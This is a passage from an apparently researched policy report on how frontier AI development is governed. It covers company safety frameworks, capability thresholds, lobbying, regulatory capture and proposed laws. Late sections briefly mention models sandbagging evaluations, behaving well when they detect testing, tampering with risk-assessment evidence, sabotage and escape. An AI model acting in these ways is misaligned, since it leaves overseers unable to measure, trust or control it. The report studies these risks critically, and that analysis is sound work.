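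Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 but did not sign the White House Accord. Neither decision shows whether Microsoft wants company practice to become law.

All of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed some of their work, so a rule that also slowed their rivals would reduce their competitive disadvantage. Google DeepMind would have to submit its models to the body that Hassabis proposed, but it could also help shape that body's standards. Meta would avoid a limit on its laboratory if each company continued to set its own pace.

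### The race also speeds up AI

The race to the top works better for a leading company, which has more influence over its rivals, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". When Anthropic releases a stronger model, its rivals have a reason to train stronger ones too, and the reputation that attracts safety-minded researchers also helps the company build its next model.

Mowshowitz goes further than Amodei, describing Anthropic as racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's safety practices, the "top" that others are supposed to reach, are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals could copy all of those practices and still be unsafe, and the technology would have arrived sooner.

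He also cites a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If a company in second place can spread good practice almost as well, the benefits of the race are a weak argument for being first. Amodei has other reasons for wanting to stay near the frontier. He says today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong with AI, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But a company could study strong models without having the strongest, and the worry about authoritarian states is a reason for some democratic country to lead, not for Anthropic in particular to do so.

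Amodei claims that a company like Anthropic can make AI less risky than if it had never existed. Testing that claim would require weighing the safety practices Anthropic has spread against how much it has sped up AI development. Amodei relies on the company's track record, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does so only some of the time. Even a perfect record of sacrifice would not show how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. The best argument for the strategy may be Amodei's fifth principle, because a legal limit on pace would let safety practices spread while restraining the race to build AI faster. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's competition with its rivals continues to speed up development.

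### Did competition make rivals copy?

The most direct evidence is Amodei's account of his recruits. He was in a good position to see what happened, but he has an interest in the conclusion, and he did not name the companies or practices involved. He also asked the recruits to send the message, so rivals may have been responding to a campaign by Anthropic's chief executive as much as to the job market. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice the company is known for, which could mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good. Even so, this pressure favours practices that are easy to mention in a job interview, and those may not be the ones that reduce risk the most.

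The spread of safety frameworks fits Amodei's theory, but it fits other explanations too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Companies also worry about lawsuits, and their safety researchers read one another's work. The evidence for Amodei's theory would be much stronger if internal records showed that managers adopted a practice after losing job candidates because the company lacked it, or if the companies that compete hardest for the same researchers were the first to copy one another.

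Outside evaluation is a more recent test. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman backed independent auditors the same month, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By 29 September, six companies had promised in the White House Accord to use external auditors or evaluators. Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to his own. But seventeen days is little time for recruits to change a rival's policy, and the companies made the promise in an agreement with the White House. The idea also weakened as it spread, because an external auditor may have far less access than an employee.

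Meta fits the theory least well. It hires from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet Zuckerberg distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord with the White House. It made each company responsible for its own technology, which was already his position, so he may have conceded little by signing. Still, he accepted the accord's clause on outside auditors after publicly declining to follow his competitors.

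## The view that governments must set the limits

Amodei wants companies to try out safety measures and legislators to make the successful ones compulsory. Others think this gives companies too much influence over laws that are meant to restrain them. Tom Wheeler, for example, complains that the White House Accord lets companies define their own oversight. Supporters of this view want elected governments to decide how much risk a developer may take, because nobody elected the people who run AI companies, delay costs those companies money, and the largest ones may use their influence to get rules that suit them. Each reason applies even without the others. A charity that built frontier models, for instance, would have no shareholders to please, but it would still expose people to risks they had no say in.

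### Nobody elected them

Five days after Amodei's September essay, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether Amodei should be the one to plan a slowdown. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but he thinks an industry should not shape the system that regulates it, however good its leaders' intentions.

Technical knowledge doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to fail, but the people who live below it should have a say in whether to build it. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers may know best how likely Claude is to help someone make a weapon. That doesn't entitle them to decide what chance of a catastrophe is worth taking for faster medical research, least of all on behalf of people who have never used Claude.

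One reply is that Americans elected Trump, who chose to leave safety to the companies. This gives the White House Accord some democratic authority, but not much, because Congress never voted on it. The accord also gives people in other countries no voice, although an American law would have the same problem. Karpf points out that elected governments already have powers they could use. He cites Lina Khan's argument that her former agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

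### Delay costs them money

A company that tests its own model and concludes that it is too dangerous to release gives up revenue and may fall behind a rival, but if it wrongly concludes that the model is safe, other people bear much of the harm. These incentives can affect the company's judgment even if nobody lies, because test results are often ambiguous and managers under pressure may choose the more convenient reading.

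Karpf cites Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

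Whether a company postpones its share sale is a crude test of its leader's sincerity. Sam Altman, whom Karpf trusts less than Amodei, passed it by postponing OpenAI's listing. Anthropic also put off a training run in November, presumably to its own disadvantage. But the conflict of interest remains, because Anthropic chose when to stop and will choose when to resume.

The same conflict could affect the embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company. Banks admit government supervisors because the law makes them. Karpf asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. If the company's backers paid a similar salary, the evaluator would depend on them. An evaluator paid a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company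 Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators. But Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. A legal duty would stop a company from removing evaluators, though it would not close the pay gap.

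### How companies can shape public rules

Companies still have influence when a government sets the limits, because they can try to capture the regulator. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms welcome strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome.

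The best evidence on how this might happen comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They conducted 17 interviews early that year with policy experts in government, research and civil society, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count.

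The most common route was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. Companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or draw them into technical arguments that the companies are better equipped to win. They also publish their own safety practices, which legislators may then treat as the natural starting point. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's safety framework and the White House commitments, both from 2023. Amodei calls much the same process a race to the top. Whether it is a success or a form of capture depends on how good the practices are and what legislators would otherwise have considered.

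Nine interviews covered how developers control information, for example by choosing what to reveal about their models. One expert noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said that companies pick out examples of responsible use to make regulation look less necessary.

Companies can also gain influence by hiring people from government. Cédric O had been a senior French official and a critic of the technology industry before he co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have covered the company. In Washington, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered, but some expected more of them once laws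 were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules.

Companies can also exert influence through universities, a concern raised in ten interviews. Academics who study large models often need a company's money or computing power, and this can steer them towards research useful to the company.

The study gives only weak support to the popular charge that big AI companies want rules their rivals can't afford. Most interviewees feared instead that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. This is still true for a start-up hoping to build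 a frontier model, but not for a small company that trains cheaper models.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against assuming that they have. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

### What companies did about three laws

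In May 2023, Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. The year before, OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose models like its own as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties under the AI Act. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open models and to raise its computing threshold so that fewer models exceeded it. Once the Act was law, most leading developers signed the code of practice on complying with it, but Meta refused in July 2025.

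California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to have safety plans and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his own company would have had to comply. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

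A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower transparency law. Anthropic had endorsed it three weeks earlier. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or reached a testing agreement with the federal government.

Companies have therefore supported binding rules, including some that would have cost them money. But the law that Anthropic endorsed outright was the milder of the two California bills, and it mostly required things the company already did. Companies' public positions may also overstate their support for regulation, since Wei and colleagues found that many firms that support it in public are much less supportive in private.

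### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

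OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-safeguards group Alliance for Secure AI, complained there that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The totals don't support his claim, because they combine spending by companies that want different laws.

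In the 2026 elections, two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought each other over AI. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

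The Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, as Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go towards elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, though such donations can free up other money for elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network.

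The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI, was running for Congress. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, by Stan's count, but Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future did little better in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency committees lost nine of twelve competitive races, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still have worked in ways that election results don't show, because legislators who fear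 a multimillion-dollar campaign against them may never propose a strict bill.

### Stopping development by law

Some people want governments to stop the most advanced AI work altogether. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, so that they and outside experts could write shared safety protocols. The letter made the argument from legitimacy, saying such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yet it asked those leaders to act first, with governments imposing a moratorium only if the companies did not pause quickly. Musk, who launched his own AI company that year, signed the letter, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and thousands of others. No leading company announced a pause in response, and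 no government imposed one.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, rather than rely on companies to limit themselves voluntarily. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

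The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and says that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor them. This criticism was harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused some training by then. But each had decided for itself how much to pause and for how long, and Sanders's main objection was to companies making those decisions themselves.

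*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, may define its terms too broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which on a strict reading could cover models already on sale. It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, which existing models can do. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so much would depend on how the new department interpreted these terms. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby the department over that interpretation.

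Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division and a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Their support is more telling than a chief executive's because they were arguing against their employers' financial interests. Steinhauser praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders also wants an agreement, which he compares to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, but under his bill the domestic pause would begin without one.

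Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but Trump could still veto the bill.

### Would governments do any better?

Regulators often lack the expertise to judge a frontier model. Wei and colleagues accept this and consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A government can still have companies report what their models can do and leave officials to decide what is acceptable. To do this well, it needs staff who can tell when a company's figures are misleading. Wei and colleagues recommend paying for that expertise with public money. At the time of their interviews, industry was funding some technical posts in government, which filled a gap but also gave companies another way to influence government.

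Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and many others, who could press a central regulator to protect them. The licensed private regulators it proposes would also need safeguards against capture, since the experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought companies could capture private auditors and standards bodies in much the same way.

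James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals, but a company may benefit from costly rules and still be sincere in asking for them. People who accuse others of regulatory capture can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, and cite Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm as an example. The two men later funded the campaign for light regulation.

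The details of a rule are better evidence than its sponsor's motives. SB 1047 would have done little to help a company shut out start-ups, because it exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. A limit on the pace of the whole industry is harder to judge, because it would reduce Anthropic's revenue while helping to protect its lead. Legislators can adopt such an idea without letting whoever proposed it write the terms. They could require embedded evaluators, as Amodei suggests, but pay them from a compulsory levy on all frontier developers and restrict how soon evaluators may join a company they have assessed.

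## Can a company bind itself with its own safety thresholds?

Karpf's complaint that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way applies to every developer that sets its own limits. Safety frameworks are the companies' main answer to this complaint, because they are meant to set the limits before a company has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it. Whether this works depends on the framework's details, especially who can change it.

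### From a feared harm to a decision

A company using a safety framework gets from a general worry to a decision about a particular model in seven steps:

1. The company names a harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. It fixes a capability threshold. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), this is the minimum set of abilities that a model would need to cause the harm.
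3. It sets dates for testing, which may depend on the calendar, on progress in training or on a planned release.
4. Evaluators test the model, usually on safer tasks that stand in for the harm. To learn whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI tests skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work.
5. The company compares the result with the threshold minus a margin. The margin allows for errors in the test and for improvement in the model before the next one.
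6. If the result is above that lower line, the company strengthens its safeguards.
7. Someone with authority decides whether to continue training the model or to release it.

If a company leaves out a danger at the first step, it has no threshold to test for. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind still has a tentative threshold for harmful manipulation. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None specifically covers cyberattacks, although Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities as his main reason for wanting stricter law. Anthropic has other ways of dealing with dangers outside the policy, but they don't set a level of hacking ability that would trigger a response.

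### An example with two checkpoints

Suppose a company worries that its next model could break into well-defended computer networks. It builds a test of 100 hacking tasks, and its experts judge that a model able to complete 60 of them could do serious damage, so it sets the threshold at 60. The company plans to test the model every two months and expects the score to rise by no more than 15 points between tests, so it subtracts a margin of 15 and acts at 45. A model that scores just under 45 should still be under 60 at the next test.

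After two months of training, the model scores 40, and the company continues. After four months, it scores 54, which is still below the threshold, but at 7 points a month it would get there in less than four weeks. The company stops the run, and the chief executive may authorise the last two months of training only once the company has better security and monitoring.

Small changes to the procedure would have led to a different decision about the same model:

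| | Score after two months | Score after four months | Decision after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 40 | 54 | Stop and strengthen safeguards |
| Weak test | 28 | 42 | Continue |
| Second test postponed | 40 | No test | Continue |
| Threshold raised to 75 | 40 | 54 | Continue |

In the second row, the evaluators gave the model poor tools, which lowered its score by 12 points on each test. The company sees a score of 42 and continues training. When training ends two months later, the model's true score is 68, but it scores only 56 on the weak test. That is high enough to make the company act, but its managers will think the model is still below the threshold, which it passed about five weeks earlier.

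In the third row, the company waits until the end of the run to test the model and gets an accurate score of 68. By then, it has been running the model for about five weeks without protections it had considered necessary. A model that can break into networks endangers the company training it and anyone its agents can reach over the internet, even before release. If the model were dangerous only after release, the delay would have done no harm, because the company could still add safeguards first.

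Raising the threshold to 75 also raises the lower line from 45 to 60. The model's score of 54 is now below that line and no longer matters, although the model is as capable as before.

In practice, companies combine test scores with other evidence. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results alongside other evidence. The committee may also ask for slower studies, such as trials by human experts. Because an attacker may find a way around a model's refusals, OpenAI also tests a version that rarely refuses requests, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A committee can use its judgment to correct a misleading score, but it can also explain away an inconvenient one.

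Testing can also be dangerous, because a company that waits for a test result before adding safeguards has to run a possibly dangerous model without them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to require monitoring for every evaluation in which its stronger models use tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

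### How three frameworks compare

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps but commit the companies to different things. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and loss of control |
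| When it assesses models | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of much riskier models | Before major deployments, and during development if it forecasts a severe risk | Before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and again after large gains in ability |
| Required response | Maintain stated protections and explain why the benefits justify the risks | Safeguards before deployment at the High level; a halt at the Critical level until it has set standards for safeguards | Adequate security, and an acceptable remaining risk before deployment |
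| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An "appropriate governance function" |
| If rivals are less careful | No firm promise to delay | May relax safeguards, under conditions | May accept more risk of misuse |

All three companies set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but at different points. OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its overall pace of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause, or if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost. A company whose pace tripled because of automation would cross Anthropic's threshold but could stay below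 OpenAI's measure of speed. Google DeepMind gives no figure for its lower threshold for AI research, which is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

A speed-up can also be confirmed only late. In OpenAI's example of a new generation of models every four weeks, the company would have about three new generations before three months of measurement confirmed the speed-up. OpenAI could act sooner if it recognised that it had built a superhuman AI researcher, and Anthropic could act on a doubling that it only expected. Those judgments would come early enough to be useful, but colleagues could easily dispute them.

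OpenAI has the most direct rule about what happens next. For a model at the Critical level, it undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company generally does not specify how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and its committee and executives decide what is sufficient.

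Google DeepMind can postpone a release, or a risky use inside the company, until it has better safeguards on how people use the model. But a lack of these safeguards never delays further training. Poor security for the model's files could delay training, unless the company decides that its existing security is adequate.

Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On sabotage, for instance, it commits to publishing its assessment of the risk. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and it writes of its industry-wide recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company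 promised in the first version of the policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

METR counted twelve company policies with provisions on accountability but only eight that set conditions for halting development.

The person who makes the final decision usually also runs the business. At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule them or decide without consulting them. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Google DeepMind doesn't name the people or the committee responsible. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a mostly favourable review, calls the framework's governance section "thin".

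### When rivals move first

If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with few safeguards, a company that holds back its own may prevent little harm. Anthropic argues that holding back could even make things worse. If careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

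Anthropic therefore promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated research. It will delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, until it has contained the risk or lost the lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. Neither promise covers the case in which a less careful rival is close behind, when the temptation to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, the decision must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

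OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in place unless it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. Even then, it may relax its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. This rule prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it gives OpenAI more room to lower its standards if the least careful developer lowers its own.

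Google DeepMind has no special procedure for this. It lists rival models among several considerations when it judges how much risk from misuse to accept, and it does not promise to announce when they have changed its decision. It does not list them when it judges safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. The distinction is sensible, because a criminal who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from a second one, but a rival's unsafe model does not make Google DeepMind's own model any less likely to escape.

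Security is an example of what these exceptions can mean in practice. For models that can automate AI research, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend protection at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, which should keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Neither company promises to reach level 4 on its own. Anthropic commits to ambitious security research projects, and Google DeepMind emphasises that the field must adopt the standard "as a whole". The companies may be right that acting alone would achieve less, but while they all wait, none has the protection they agree is necessary.

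### Tests that models outgrow

A test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only when the model does badly. If the model fails easy hacking tasks, it probably can't break into a bank. If it completes all of them, the evaluators know only that its ability exceeds what the test can measure, and a much more dangerous successor would get the same perfect score.

OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. OpenAI also used private tests and expert assessments, because a public benchmark can't measure differences between models that reach its maximum score.

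Developers can write harder tests, but these take time to build and may not stay useful for long. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers because they are quick enough to keep up with frequent releases. More informative studies, such as experiments in which people try to do laboratory work with a model's help, are slow and expensive. As models improve faster, a company needs these studies more often but has less time to do them.

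Once a company can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model is not inclined to misbehave. Anthropic expects this to happen with sabotage. At first, a company may be able to argue that its models are not capable enough to carry it out unnoticed. Later, it will need evidence from monitoring and from studies of how its models behave.

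That evidence is harder to trust. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, or it may deliberately do badly, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". OpenAI responds by using tests that overcome sandbagging, or else by assuming that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be. Anthropic adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Evaluators would then have to consider whether the systems they are assessing had tampered with the evidence.

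When a model has outgrown a test, the cautious response is to treat the threshold as crossed until someone shows otherwise. OpenAI did this in August 2026, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, but a company that waits for proof of danger may be relying on a test that can no longer provide it.

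### Who can move the threshold

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it warned about Astra, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger.

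The threshold led OpenAI to pause some work and tighten its security. But the company was still defining the security requirements after it had built the model that needed them, which a framework should prevent. By then, the people deciding how much protection was enough already had a valuable product waiting.

Google DeepMind can adjust its lower threshold in a similar way. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may respond by "updating the alert threshold" if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable correction if the original threshold was too low, but to an outsider it would look much the same as raising the threshold to let a model through.

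Anthropic revised its thresholds three times between April and July 2026. In July, it decided that the threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up its researchers but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources of progress were running out. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case progress might well continue at a steady pace. The reasoning is coherent, but the change means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering the response.

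Developers reply that fixed rules become outdated, and Anthropic's record includes some good examples. Its first policy required testing every three months, and the company found that this took up time teams could have spent improving the tests. In 2024 it dropped a fixed sixfold margin because the science of evaluation could not justify such a precise number. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that can copy themselves and keep running without help, after concluding that early forms of this ability did not require them. Anthropic now considers specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

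A company that stuck to an obsolete test would keep its word without making anyone safer. It might also delay useful models for no reason, or miss a danger that nobody had foreseen when it wrote the test. These are reasons to revise thresholds, but it doesn't follow that a company should be free to loosen them while a model is waiting for approval.

A company could allow itself to revise its thresholds but not to loosen one so that a particular model passes. It could apply a stricter threshold immediately but a looser one only to models it had not yet begun to train. If a threshold was stopping a plainly harmless model, the company could ask an outside body to approve an exception.

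The existing rules for changing frameworks are weaker than this. Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and the chief executive makes the final decision, as with releases. Google DeepMind leaves the review to its "appropriate corporate governance bodies". None of the three lets anyone outside its own governing bodies block a change.

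## Who writes the technical standards, and whom do they serve?

A company that designs its own test for dangerous abilities can clear a dangerous model by giving it poor tools or testing it too late. A technical standard would limit that freedom. But most of the people who know how to run these tests work for AI companies, so the companies also have a lot of influence over the standards.

### From one laboratory's test to a legal duty

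In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 could help someone plan a biological attack. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but differences this small could be due to chance. Researchers call this a human uplift study because it measures how much a model improves people's performance.

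Fifteen months later, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, published *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes how its members test for dangerous abilities. A company can use three kinds of test, in order of difficulty. It can begin with a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, for example, it probably adds little danger. If it doesn't, the company can look for bottlenecks, which are skills that most people lack and would need to cause a disaster. A novice may be able to read about a pathogen but not handle it in a laboratory, so evaluators test whether the model can teach laboratory skills. If no bottleneck remains, the company can run a larger uplift study that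 simulates much of an attack. Novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare their success rates.

The report leaves companies a lot of discretion because it accepts any method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety. Suppose 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 30 succeed with it. A company could call this a rise of 20 percentage points or a threefold increase. One common statistical test gives about a one-in-twenty chance of a gap this large if the model made no difference, while another gives about one in ten. Another company might recruit biology students instead of novices and get a much smaller gap. To make the results comparable, a standard would have to specify who takes part, how long they get, what help the model gives them and how evaluators analyse the scores.

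Relative assessments need fixed rules too. If each model may be slightly more capable than the last safe one, and then becomes the baseline for the next, small increases can add up to a large one without the total increase being tested. A standard could prevent this by requiring companies to keep comparing new models with one that has gone through the full set of tests.

The same methods soon appeared in public rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists human uplift studies among the ways to evaluate the most capable models. It also lets a company do less work on a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed, much like the Forum's relative assessment. The dates don't show who borrowed from whom, because Forum members were commenting on drafts of the Code in the months when the Forum published its report.

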